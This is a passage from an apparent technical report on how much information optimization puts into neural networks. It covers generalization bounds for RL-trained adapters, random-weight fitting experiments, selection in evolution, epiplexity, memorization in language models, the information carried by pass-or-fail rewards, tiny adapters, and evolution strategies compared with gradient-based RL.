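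In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) applied this to a language model with 4 billion parameters. They kept the pretrained weights fixed and described only what changed. They used RL to train a teacher with a large adapter, then trained a student to imitate it. The student had only 16 adjustable numbers in each of 249 places, and they rounded each number to one of five values. Storing these numbers takes about 9,250 bits before further compression.

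For a set of 456,285 math problems, the formula above gives a possible drop of about 8 points at 9,250 bits. Zhu and colleagues used a version that also allows for randomness in the model's answers. Across math, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the student's guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 points below its measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the base model's. A more conventional adapter on the same model had so many parameters that its bound was useless.

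The bound counts only the bits in the student, although finding the student required the much larger teacher. Like optimization power, the number of bits measures the result, not the search. It is also an upper limit on how improbable such an improvement is, because many other adapters might do equally well.

### Guess-and-check experiments

With a small enough network, researchers can draw weights at random until the network fits the training examples. The base-2 logarithm of the average number of draws is the improbability of a fit in bits. A function that assigns yes-or-no labels at random fits n examples with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so fitting 32 examples would take about 4 billion draws on average. A network with random weights may need far fewer draws if its architecture favors simple functions and the examples follow a simple rule.

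One of the earlier studies, *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost* (2020), compared training with random drawing without having to wait, on every run, for a random network that happened to fit the data. (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the usual small-batch form of gradient descent.) It trained 10,000 to a million networks from different starting weights and counted how often each function appeared on a test set. It asked whether training finds a function about as often as its share of the random networks that fit the data would predict, and concluded that it almost does.

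In 2022 Chiang and colleagues drew whole networks at random until one fit the training data, and reported that it did about as well on new data as a network trained by gradient descent, at least on very simple tasks. They proposed the volume hypothesis, which holds that among networks that fit the training data, those that generalize well fill far more of the parameter space than those that don't. If so, gradient descent would not need a special bias toward networks that generalize well to find them.

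Peleg and Hein disagreed with Chiang and colleagues. In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024), they used up to 32 training examples and found that randomly drawn networks generalized worse than trained ones. Wider networks generalized better when trained by gradient descent, but not when drawn at random. Peleg and Hein attributed the earlier result to how Chiang and colleagues had initialized their networks and normalized the loss.

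Theory gives some reason to expect random drawing to work when a simple explanation exists. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024) relates the number of examples random drawing needs to the probability p that a random network computes exactly the right function. The number grows with −log p, the function's improbability in bits, so a function with twice as many bits needs about twice as many examples.

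*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) extends this to deep networks with continuous weights. Suppose a network with 10 neurons per layer could explain the data, and the actual network has 1,000. The large network contains the small one if 10 neurons in each layer take no input from 990 of the neurons in the layer before. This fixes about 10 × 1,000 of the million connections between adjacent layers and leaves the other 99 percent almost free. One small solution therefore corresponds to an enormous volume of large ones. Madhow and Wang prove that a network drawn uniformly from those that fit the data will probably generalize, given enough examples, though drawing one this way is infeasible.

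In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) suggest that the experiments disagreed because they used different amounts of data. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 examples. Yang and colleagues used many more, and found that typical networks that fit the data often did about as well as trained ones, or better. Pakman and colleagues tested amounts of data between these two, using image classifiers with about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1.

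Drawing networks until one succeeded would have taken far too long, so the researchers used a random walk that flips a few weights at a time. The walk keeps a running estimate of how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy. It avoids combinations estimated to be common, so it eventually spends equal time on common and rare ones, at which point the estimate is approximately right. The longest runs took more than three weeks.

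The table shows the test accuracy of a typical random network that fits all its training images, next to that of a network trained by gradient descent, for the smallest of the three architectures. MNIST contains handwritten digits and Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing, each in ten categories.

| Data | Training images | Typical random fit | Gradient descent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% |
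| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% |

The gap shrinks from 30 points to 13.5 on MNIST and from 27 to 9 on Fashion-MNIST. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient descent generally diminishes with more data. But the ratio of errors grew on MNIST, where the random network made 1.7 times as many mistakes as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4.

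### What gradient descent adds to the architecture

For a network that fits its training data and also does well on new data, the selected information splits into a sum:

selected bits = −log₂ P(fits) − log₂ P(does as well on new data, given that it fits).

Random guessing would label all 600 images in ten categories correctly with probability 10⁻⁶⁰⁰, so if random networks did no better, the fitting term would be about 2,000 bits. It is probably smaller for real images, since random networks favor simple functions. Even 2,000 bits is far below the 76,000 needed to specify every weight. Gradient descent makes it feasible to find a fit, which would otherwise take an impossibly large number of random draws.

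The remaining term depends on which network training finds among those that fit the training data. If the volume hypothesis were exactly right, a typical network that fits the data would do as well as the trained one, and this term would be about 1 bit. The results in the table imply that it is larger. Pakman and colleagues measured densities only within a ten-point range of accuracies around the most common value. That range usually excludes the accuracy gradient descent achieved, so their data don't give a value for this term.

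Selected information doesn't include the architecture's contribution, because the architecture is already part of the reference. If a new design made good networks a million times more common, the selected information of a trained network would fall by about 20 bits, even though the network worked just as well. The experiments suggest that much of a network's ability to generalize comes from its architecture, while gradient descent accounts for its low loss. But the experiments used very small networks, and the split could be different in large ones.

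### Starting from a pretrained model

A trained network is far less improbable when the reference is a pretrained model with small random changes to its weights. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made 5,000 randomly altered copies of a language model, tested them on a task, and chose each answer by a vote among the best 50. For models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, this mostly matched or beat standard RL methods with the same training compute.

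Picking the best of 5,000 altered copies takes about 12 bits of selection, and specifying which 50 to keep takes about 400. Part of the improvement came from better formatting of answers rather than better reasoning, but Gan and Isola found the same was true of some of the standard methods. Among models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the larger the model, the greater the share of altered copies that improved on the original. In a toy experiment on predicting curves, the method failed without pretraining because small changes to random weights had almost no effect.

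Some abilities are harder to reach. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) repeated the search with 300 altered copies per model. It found improved copies for grade-school math in 12 of 18 models, but found none in any model for the three behaviors that tolerated the least variation in the weights. Those behaviors probably need more than 8 bits, though the experiment can't show how many more.

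There is no reliable estimate of the bits for frontier-scale models relative to either reference. Scherlis and Belrose's largest network had 31 million parameters, and Zhu and colleagues note that nobody has shown that changes to much larger models can be compressed enough without losing accuracy. Applying 39 bits per parameter to the 70-billion-parameter model from earlier would give 2.7 trillion bits, more than twice what its file can hold.

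That extrapolation is probably too high. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) shows that when developers increase model size and training data together, the rate at which models take in new information grows more slowly than their capacity. Bits per parameter should therefore fall as models get larger, but no one has measured by how much in frontier models.

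## What selection learns from the environment and training learns from data

A network can be extremely improbable and still hold little transmitted information about its training data, just as ten letters that selection favors in every habitat don't indicate which habitat they came from. Transmitted information is easy to overestimate because an optimizer may receive far more raw feedback than it can learn from.

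### A ten-bit lock

Suppose a lock has a ten-bit code, with all 1,024 possible codes equally likely. A thief who tries codes without repeating any needs about 512 attempts on average. Each attempt gives a yes-or-no answer that takes one bit to write down, so the thief receives about 512 bits of raw feedback but learns only the 10-bit code.

Most of the answers carry almost no information because they are nearly certain in advance. The first attempt fails with probability 1,023/1,024, so that failure carries 0.0014 bits. If the lock opens on the 512th attempt, the 511 failures together carry 1 bit, since they rule out about half the codes, and the success carries the other 9. The total is 10 bits whichever attempt succeeds.

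A thief who could ask about one digit at a time would need ten answers, each of which provides one bit. A thief who guesses at random without remembering failed codes would need 1,024 attempts on average. All three thieves learn the same 10 bits. If one of them writes down four digits and forgets the rest, the note contains 4 bits of information about the lock.

The general rule is that processing a signal can't add information about its source. If the environment affects a genome only through feedback, then

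transmitted information ≤ information in the feedback about the environment ≤ entropy of the feedback.

Either gap can be enormous.

### From offspring counts to gene frequencies

The raw feedback in natural selection is the number of offspring each organism leaves. In a sexual population of 1,000 where parents average two offspring each, these counts follow a Poisson distribution if births are independent. Each count then has an entropy of about 2.5 bits, so the whole population's counts total about 2,500 bits per generation.

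Almost all of this is luck. Suppose half the population carries variant A of a gene and half carries variant B, and the environment is equally likely to favor either one. Carriers of the favored variant average 2.05 offspring and the others average 1.95. Someone who saw all 1,000 offspring counts and each parent's variant would gain about 0.56 bits of information on which variant the environment favors.

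The gene pool keeps even less in a form that one organism can use. A genome drawn from the next generation has the favored variant with probability 51.25 percent, which amounts to 0.0005 bits. After 200 generations the favored variant has almost certainly taken over, and any one genome then carries the full bit. By that time, the population has produced about half a million bits of offspring counts. (Selection on other genes uses the same counts, so the waste is smaller than this example suggests.)

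### Genomes as records of their environment

The physicist Christoph Adami measures a genome's information about its environment by how little the sequences adapted to that environment vary. Adami, Ofria and Collier developed this measure in *Evolution of Biological Complexity* (2000). They subtract the entropy at each position in an adapted population from the maximum possible entropy of a sequence of that length.

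In this report's terms, Adami's measure is selected information with a uniform reference, so it includes whatever is useful in every environment. Genes for copying DNA count fully, even though they don't help show whether an organism came from a pond or a desert. They are evidence about the environment only if the alternatives include worlds where different genes would serve the same purpose.

Adami and colleagues compare selection to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary gatekeeper who sorts fast molecules from slow ones. *Darwinian demons, evolutionary complexity, and information maximization* (Krakauer, 2011) builds a theory on the same comparison. In its simplest model, N genotypes start equally common and the fittest one takes over. The information gained is the total fall in entropy, which is log₂ N bits. A population with 1,024 genotypes gains 10 bits by losing 1,023 of them, much as the thief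 eliminates codes.

This gain is logarithmic in the number of types, so doubling the types adds only one bit, although Krakauer calls the gain directly proportional to the loss of life. The loss also depends on how the variation is arranged. Ten genes with two variants each can make the same 1,024 types, and with recombination, selection can fix one variant of each gene separately, so the population gains 10 bits by discarding ten variants. Another version of the formula, which Krakauer credits to Eric Smith, multiplies the gain by the number of individuals. That may suit a measure of how much selection has changed a population, but a thousand copies of the winning genome contain no more information about the environment than one copy.

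Krakauer's main claim is that organisms can't exceed the complexity of their selective environment, with complexity measured as the mutual information between genomes and environments. By that measure the claim must be true, because transmitted information can't exceed the entropy of the environment. But the environment's entropy doesn't limit selected information. In the earlier example with four habitats, the environment had 2 bits of entropy, while each winning sequence represented 20 bits of selection.

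The limit can also rise over time, because organisms change the conditions that select their descendants. Krakauer suggests that this niche construction creates new distinctions in the environment for genomes to record. Learning within a lifetime is another way to gain information, since an animal can discard a false hypothesis without dying. Krakauer applies the same limit to learning, so learned behavior can be no more complex than the reward signals that shape it.

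Gaining information also reduces a population's growth, because a population that still contains inferior types grows more slowly than one made up entirely of the best type. In *The cost of information acquisition by natural selection* (2022), McGee, Kosterlitz and colleagues report that bacteria with mutations in an RNA polymerase gene did not fit Kimura's theory of this lost growth. They instead measured it as regret, which in machine-learning theory compares a learner's total performance with that of the best fixed choice in hindsight.

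Suppose there is no mutation, and the type that does best over the whole period starts as a share x of the population. Even if every other type left no descendants, the population would end up at least x times as large as one that had consisted of the best type from the start. Regret, the total shortfall in growth, is therefore at most −log₂ x doublings. For a type that starts as one in 1,024, that is ten doublings, however many generations it takes to spread through the population. The bound holds even if the environment changes along the way, though "best" then means best on average over all the changes.

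### Surprise in pretraining

Pretraining provides much denser feedback than offspring counts do. In an essay for the AI governance group Oxford AIGI, Toby Ord starts from the roughly 16 bits needed to pick one token from a large vocabulary. Once a model has learned how common each token is, the average surprise falls to about 11 bits per token. Ord estimates about 3 bits for most of training, when the model can use the preceding text to predict the next token.

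As a check, Ord assumes GPT-4 has a trillion parameters and was trained on 10 trillion tokens. At about 30 bits per parameter, the file has room for 3 bits per token, which matches the estimated surprise. The match is probably a coincidence, because experiments have found that models store about 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, GPT-4 could store only 0.2 to 0.4 bits per token.

More recent models train on far more text for their size. Morris and colleagues cite a model with 8 billion parameters, stored in a file of about 32 gigabytes, and trained on 15 trillion tokens. Even if every bit of the file recorded something about the text, the file would hold only 0.017 bits per token. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it would hold 0.002. The weights can therefore retain only a tiny part of the surprise measured during training.

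Much of that surprise isn't worth retaining. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula to the losses of language models. Its predicted loss never falls below 1.69 nats (2.4 bits) per token, however large the model and dataset become. If a model's loss is 3 bits per token, then on this estimate about 2.4 of them come from unpredictable details, such as a stranger's favorite color.

We can separate the learnable part by treating training as a way to send data. A sender and a receiver start with the same untrained network. The sender encodes the first piece of text in as many bits as the network's loss on it. Both then train on that piece, which keeps their networks identical, and repeat the process with the next. By the end, the receiver has all the text and the trained network, and the length of the message is the sum of the losses over the first pass.

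To estimate how much of this message went into the network, we subtract the bits the final network would need for the same text:

bits learned ≈ Σ (loss when the token first appeared − loss of the final model on that token).

Suppose a model averages 8 bits per token over its first million tokens, 5 over the second million and 4 over the third, and its final loss is 4 bits per token. The message encoding the text is 17 million bits long. The final model would need 12 million bits for the same text, so the network has absorbed about 5 million bits. If the text were coin flips, the loss would never fall and the estimate would be zero. A simple repeating pattern would also give a small number, because the model would learn it almost at once.

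### Structure for a limited learner

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a definition. Each program that can assign probabilities to the data within a time limit T gets a total, which is the program's length plus the average number of bits it needs to encode the data. The **epiplexity** of the data is the length of the program with the smallest total. The remaining bits in that total, which the program can't predict, are the time-bounded entropy.

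The time limit matters even when the data come from a simple source. A pseudorandom generator expands a short seed into a long string that no fast program can distinguish from coin flips. The string's Shannon entropy is only the length of the seed, but to a learner with limited time the string is almost entirely noise, and its epiplexity is close to zero.

Finzi and colleagues demonstrated this with rows of 64 cells, each either on or off. A rule updates every cell based on its own state and its two neighbors' states. There are 256 such rules, so naming one takes 8 bits. They applied a rule 48 times and trained models to predict the last row from the first. With rule 15, the models soon predicted almost perfectly and had to learn little structure to do so. With rule 30, the loss did not fall. With rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly as the models learned more patterns, so the data had high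 epiplexity.

A rule of 8 bits can therefore lead a model to learn far more than 8 bits of structure, because simulating the rule exactly would take too much computation. Similarly, the rules of chess fit in a few hundred bytes, but AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, needed a network with tens of millions of parameters. Krakauer's limit on transmitted information doesn't apply to this kind of structure. Epiplexity is the length of a program, so it is closer to selected information with a reference distribution that favors short programs.

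The order of the data can matter too. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games written with the final board either after the moves or before them. Both versions contain the same information in Shannon's sense. The board-first version is harder, because the model has to infer how the position came about, and it gave higher epiplexity. After further training, models that had learned from the board-first version were better at judging which side was ahead, but no better at chess puzzles. They stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee that the structure will help with any particular task.

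In direct measurements, structure was a tiny fraction of the information in every natural dataset tested. Text had the most structure. In a set of small images, more than 99 percent of the information was random, mainly the exact brightness of individual pixels.

They also derive a formula for an unlimited computing budget. For a dataset of D tokens whose losses follow a standard power law,

epiplexity ≈ β/(1−β) × D₀^β × D^(1−β),

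where β and D₀ describe how quickly the loss falls as data increase. With their constants for language, a trillion tokens contain about 90 billion bits of learnable structure and 2.7 trillion bits of noise. That is 0.09 bits of structure per token. Fifteen times as much text would contain only seven times as much structure. With their constants for images of 32 by 32 pixels, a trillion tokens contain about 5 billion bits of structure, even though each token is harder to predict than a token of text.

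These figures are probably too high. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation is a heuristic, since it subtracts one upper limit from another. Their more rigorous method trains a student model on text generated by a teacher model. At each step it counts only the KL divergence between the two models' predictions, which leaves out the random details of the particular text. This usually gives estimates several times smaller, though both methods tend to rank datasets in the same order.

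### Memorization and generalization

A model that has learned something from its data may have learned how such data arise, or it may have stored details of the examples it saw. Morris and colleagues split the transmitted information into these two parts. Let D be the dataset, W the trained model and S the true source of the data, such as the full distribution of English text. Then

unintended memorization = H(D|S) − H(D|S,W).

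Part of the mutual information between the dataset D and the model W is what someone who already understands the source of the data could still learn about D from W. The rest of the mutual information is generalization.

Suppose the source follows one of 16 equally likely rules, and a dataset reveals the rule along with 1,000 coin flips. A model that stores the rule and 50 of the flips carries 54 bits about the dataset. Four of those bits are generalization, and the other 50 are unintended memorization.

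Real experiments have one dataset and one model, and nobody knows the true source of English. Morris and colleagues therefore use a reference model, usually a larger one trained on much more text. If a passage takes 200 bits to encode with the reference model and 150 with the tested model, the tested model has memorized 50 bits of it. If the reference model needs fewer bits, the count is zero. The result depends on the choice of reference, because a more capable one can predict some details that would otherwise count as memorized.

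Morris and colleagues trained models on 64-token passages from the web, after removing duplicates. Larger models memorized more. A given model began to memorize less once the dataset held more information than the model could store, which happened at around 100,000 passages, depending on the model's size. Performance on new text got worse near that point, then improved rapidly with more data. The researchers suggest that a model without room for every passage has to save space by using what the passages have in common.

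They also gave models the first half of a passage and asked them to complete it. Models trained on very small datasets could complete every training passage. With large datasets, models completed training passages about as often as passages they had never seen. Generalization explained these successes, so a correct completion was not evidence that the model had stored the passage.

A related test uses a model's loss to guess whether a given passage was in its training data. Morris and colleagues fitted a formula for the test's score to results from small models. They then used it to choose dataset sizes that should give scores of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95 on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, where 0.5 is chance. The measured scores were 0.55, 0.71 and 0.96. For models with at least 100 training tokens per parameter, the formula predicts a score of 0.5. This prediction is for an average passage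 that appears once, so a passage that appears thousands of times could still be easy to detect.

### One verdict per attempt

The example of "The sky is" compared a label in pretraining with a pass-or-fail verdict in RL at a single success rate, but the gap between them changes as a model improves. If p is the model's probability of giving the correct answer, a label carries −log₂ p bits, while the average surprise of a verdict is

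H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p).

The two compare as follows.

| Chance of the correct answer | Surprise of the label | Average surprise of a verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 bits | 0.0002 bits |
| 1 in 100 | 6.6 bits | 0.08 bits |
| 1 in 10 | 3.3 bits | 0.47 bits |
| 1 in 2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 9 in 10 | 0.15 bits | 0.47 bits |
| 99 in 100 | 0.014 bits | 0.08 bits |

If the model's probabilities are accurate, a label carries at least as much information on average as a verdict on a guess, because anyone who knows the correct answer can work out the verdict. The verdict seems more informative in the last two rows because the label column covers only the case where the likely answer turns out to be right, while the verdict column averages over both outcomes.

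If each tenfold improvement in the success rate takes about the same amount of computing, a model that starts at one in 100,000 spends most of its training at success rates so low that each verdict carries almost no information. A common RL method makes this worse. It has the model try each problem several times and compares each reward with the group's average, so a group in which every attempt fails produces no update. With 32 attempts per problem, about 3 percent of groups contain a success when the success rate is one in 1,000, compared with 97 percent when it is one in ten.

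*LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, derives a bound on the information transmitted by a reinforcement learning update. The update is the product of a direction, which depends on the tokens the model produced, and a number that reflects the reward. Given the history so far, only the number depends on the unknown reward function. Whatever the model's size, the update therefore can't carry more information about the reward function than the entropy of that number, which is about 1 bit for a pass-or-fail reward.

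The article notes that this limit applies to a particular family of RL methods. A system that also learned to predict what it observes could gain much more from each attempt. The limit also doesn't restrict how improbable the resulting behavior can be, for the same reason that a 50-bit password could release a million-bit message.

Ord divides the one-bit limit by the number of tokens in an attempt. Reasoning models in 2025 often used more than 10,000 tokens per problem, which gives less than 0.0001 bits per token. For longer software tasks, Ord guesses a million tokens, which gives less than a millionth of a bit per token. Pretraining provides about 3 bits per token, and Ord estimates that training on such attempts yields 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour.

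Ord calls these figures ceilings because a model may not learn everything its feedback offers. Partial credit could raise the ceiling for RL, though a reward stored as a 32-bit number would be unlikely to provide 32 useful bits. Ord also accepts that the bits differ in value, since whether a model succeeds at a task nearly always matters and the exact wording of a hasty online comment doesn't.

That difference in value helps explain why RL works. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting every token, but only some of those predictions help it solve a problem, whereas a verdict depends directly on whether it solved the problem. If a model can already do most of what a task requires, a few bits about which of its behaviors lead to success may be enough for it to learn the task.

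The lock example shows how this depends on what the model already knows. Suppose pretraining has narrowed the code to eight candidates. Only 3 bits remain, so the thief needs 4.5 attempts on average instead of about 512. Without that knowledge, the same yes-or-no feedback is very inefficient. RL would be an impractical way to learn English from scratch, and game-playing systems that began with random networks needed enormous numbers of games.

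### Reinforcement learning with very few parameters

If RL transmits so little information, a small number of trainable parameters should be able to hold it. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) can test this. It freezes the original model, adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix, and trains only the thin matrices. At rank 1, the smallest setting, one thin matrix is a single column and the other is a single row.

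Thinking Machines trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 10,000 math problems, with 32 attempts at each. Each attempt was marked right or wrong, which provides at most one bit, so the model received at most about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for this model has 3 million parameters, more than enough to store that information, and training only the adapter worked as well as training all 8 billion parameters. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1-Zero received at most 5.3 million bits from 5.3 million attempts, and Thinking Machines predicts that a small adapter could reproduce its training. In supervised training, where the feedback is much denser, small adapters began to fall behind full training, apparently because they ran out of capacity.

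*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) went much further. Its method finds the strongest directions in each weight matrix, mixes them using fixed random matrices, and trains only a few numbers that control the mixture. All layers can share these numbers. With 13 of them, stored in 26 bytes, RL raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on a set of grade-school math problems from 76 to 91 percent. With 120, the model reached 95 percent.

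The trained adapter is 26 bytes, or 208 bits, so it can't contain more than 208 bits of information about the rewards. The model made four attempts at each of 7,500 problems in each of three passes, and so received 90,000 rewards. The adapter can store at most one bit for every 430 rewards.

The gain on grade-school problems may partly reflect the test's format. In a second set of results, the same untrained model scored 88 percent on those problems, which leaves much less to learn. The harder tests are a better indication of how much the model learned. Average accuracy across all six tests in that set was as follows.

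| Trained parameters | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 40.3% |
| 13 | 50.1% |
| 196 | 53.2% |
| All 7.6 billion | 55.2% |

Training thirteen parameters gave about two thirds of the improvement from full training. The model probably already contained the knowledge needed for these problems, and Morris and colleagues suggest that training mainly changed its style, for example by making it write longer solutions. Larger models needed fewer trained parameters to get close to their best performance. Llama models needed about ten times as many as Qwen models, perhaps because Qwen's pretraining included similar problems. All the tests were in mathematics.

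Supervised training did much worse with the same tiny adapters, reaching 83 percent with 13 parameters and 84 percent with 120. According to the paper, a worked solution doesn't indicate which of its details matter, so training pushes the model to store them all. With RL, useful features correlate with higher rewards, while irrelevant ones average out over many attempts. This supports the view that a few bits relevant to the task can be more useful than many general ones. But the supervised runs used solutions from another source, and the paper notes that training on the model's own solutions might give different results.

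In another experiment, *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained small adapters on 100 problems to imitate models that had already gone through full RL. The adapters had 0.27 to 0.49 percent as many parameters as the original models and matched the RL models' accuracy on two math tests, for all four pairs of models. The paper concludes that the adapter captures the entire change that RL made. Equal accuracy on two tests doesn't establish this, since the models could still differ elsewhere. The adapters also had richer feedback than RL provides, because they could copy the RL models' full probability distribution at every token.

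Enough capacity doesn't guarantee successful training. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) used RL to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on the Enigmata puzzle collection. An ordinary rank-8 adapter solved 11.8 percent of the test puzzles, compared with 19.1 percent when all the weights could change. An adapter with a different structure solved 20.6 percent with a small fraction of the parameters. Each result comes from a single run, so the exact order is uncertain. But a rank-8 adapter can store far more information than the rewards could supply, so limited capacity is unlikely to explain its low score. More likely, the adapter's structure determines how easily gradient descent finds a good solution.

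## Experiments that apply both kinds of optimizer to the same network

Training the same network once with gradients and once with random mutation and selection can isolate the effect of the search process, because the architecture, storage capacity and task stay fixed. Comparing the bits in a genome with those in a weight file can't isolate that effect, because the two also differ in size, in what they encode and in the task they serve.

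### Small mutations follow the slope

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, studied a very simple form of evolution, with one network and no population. Each mutation adds a small random number to every weight, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the loss is then recalculated. If the loss hasn't risen, the mutation stays. If it has risen by ΔL, the mutation stays with probability e^(−βΔL), and otherwise the old weights return. A larger β makes mutations that raise the loss less likely to stay, and an infinite β rejects them all.

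They proved that as the mutations get smaller, this procedure becomes gradient descent with added noise. The one-weight network from earlier, with the loss (w − 3)² and a slope of −6 at w = 0, shows why. Suppose β is 1 and each mutation adds or subtracts 0.01 with equal probability. Adding 0.01 lowers the loss, so that change always stays. Subtracting 0.01 raises the loss by 0.06, so that change stays 94 percent of the time. On average, each attempt raises w by about 0.0003, as would a gradient step with a learning rate of 0.00005. The general rule for finite β is

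average change in w = −(βσ²/2) · ∂L/∂w.

Single attempts move w by 0.01, far more than 0.0003, so one run looks mostly random. When β is infinite, the average step is about 0.4σ downhill, however steep the slope is.

The proof doesn't depend on the architecture, but it assumes that the loss depends only on the weights and that each mutation is small enough that the loss changes almost linearly across it. To test the proof, Whitelam and colleagues trained a network with 90 weights to reproduce a sine wave, rejecting every harmful mutation. The average of 1,000 runs closely followed gradient descent, weight by weight, with some discrepancy in the largest weights. For a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 weights, the average of 100 runs was nearly identical to the network that gradient descent produced. The match broke down when they made the mutations 1,000 times larger, although fairly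 large mutations can still train a network.

In the 90-weight comparison, gradient descent took a million steps and received 90 slopes at each step, or 90 million numbers in total. Each mutation run made 10 million attempts and received one accept-or-reject result per attempt, or at most 10 million bits. But the weight files have the same capacity, and the average losses were about equal, so the optimization power was also about equal. (The KL divergence can differ, because mutation scatters the runs more widely.) The amount of raw feedback and the number of evaluations therefore don't determine how much selected information a search produces.

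The result doesn't cover recombination, mutations that change the network's structure, or populations whose members exchange weights. Whitelam and colleagues note that more complicated schemes of this kind don't reduce to simple gradient descent.

### How an evolution strategy works

An evolution strategy (ES) scores a whole group of mutated copies before each change to the model. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied a simple version to language models. It repeats four steps:

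1. Make N copies of the model, and add a different random perturbation εᵢ, scaled by σ, to the weights of each copy.
2. Score every copy on the task.
3. Turn each score into a z-score Zᵢ by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation.
4. Average the perturbations, weighted by their z-scores, and move the original model that way:

w ← w + (α/N) Σ Zᵢ εᵢ,

where α sets the size of the step. Copies with above-average scores pull the model toward them, and copies with below-average scores push it away. The algorithm then discards all the copies and makes new ones.

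Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, both starting at zero, and its score is 2a + b. Four copies have these perturbations:

| Perturbation (a, b) | Score | z-score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 1.34 |
| (1, −1) | 1 | 0.45 |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | −0.45 |
| (−1, −1) | −3 | −1.34 |

The weighted average is (0.89, 0.45). This is exactly the direction of the gradient, (2, 1), although the algorithm never calculated a slope.

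### Thirty scores or one gradient

The example works so well because four perturbations cover two weights evenly. Thirty random perturbations can't do that for billions of weights. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, calculated how far the model moves when the reward is a straight slope. With d weights and N copies, the expected movement along the gradient is α, while the typical movement sideways is

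α √[(d − 1)/N].

| Weights | Scores | Sideways movement per unit uphill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 30 | 5.8 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.1 |
| 4 billion | 30 | 11,500 |

Backpropagation, the standard method for calculating gradients, gives every slope at once, whether there are 1,000 or 4 billion. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) estimates that working backward through a network takes twice as much arithmetic as running it forward. A gradient requires both, so calculating one takes about as much arithmetic as scoring the network three times on the same data.

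Hoy and colleagues scored each copy on 200 pass-or-fail problems. Each score has 201 possible values, so it carries at most 7.7 bits, and thirty scores carry at most 230 bits. The perturbations add no information about the task because they come from a random number generator. A gradient for the same model contains 4 billion numbers, but it can't contain more information about the data than the data do. Its main advantage is that backpropagation uses the network's known connections to calculate how each weight affects the output, while ES can only try changes and measure the score.

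ES and ordinary RL differ in the same way, even when both start from pass-or-fail rewards. RL uses backpropagation to compute the direction of each update, whereas ES multiplies a random direction by a score.

### Evolution strategies on language models

Qiu and colleagues used 30 copies to train all the weights of seven models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Earlier work had used 10,000 or more copies for models with at most a few million parameters. The main task was Countdown, which asks for an arithmetic expression that combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, if the numbers are 100, 50, 6 and 3 and the target is 950, one answer is 100 × (6 + 3) + 50.

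When each method used the same number of problem evaluations, ES raised average accuracy by 36 percentage points. GRPO, the RL method that compares attempts within a group, raised it by 21 points, and PPO, another standard RL method, raised it by 18. ES usually needed less than a fifth as many evaluations as RL to reach the same accuracy.

A replication found a different order. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, used the same ES code with a different implementation of GRPO. They tested two models on Countdown and three sets of math problems, and GRPO won seven of the eight comparisons. Both studies report Countdown scores for these two models:

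| Model | Method | Qiu and colleagues | Abdi and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | ES | 37.3% | 53.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | GRPO | 14.8% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | ES | 16.8% | 15.2% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | GRPO | 14.5% | 37.6% |

GRPO's scores differ far more between the studies than ES's scores do, so much of ES's original advantage probably came from a weak GRPO baseline. This is despite Qiu and colleagues having tuned GRPO's settings for each model while using one fixed set for ES.

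Hoy and colleagues got similar accuracy from ES and GRPO on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. On Countdown, 100 rounds of ES with 30 copies raised accuracy from 20.5 to 75.1 percent, compared with 74.5 percent for GRPO. After 300 rounds, ES was ahead on all four tasks, by 1.5 to 5 points. But the shorter ES runs took 3.7 times as much computation as GRPO, and the longer runs 11 times as much.

The training settings allow a rough estimate of how much feedback each method received. In 100 rounds, the copies of the network in ES produced 600,000 answers, but ES used only 3,000 average scores, which carry at most 23,000 bits in total. GRPO used about 40,000 answers and received at most one bit for each, or about 40,000 bits in total. The two methods reached almost the same accuracy, and their upper limits on feedback differ by less than a factor of two, although ES needed 15 times as many answers.

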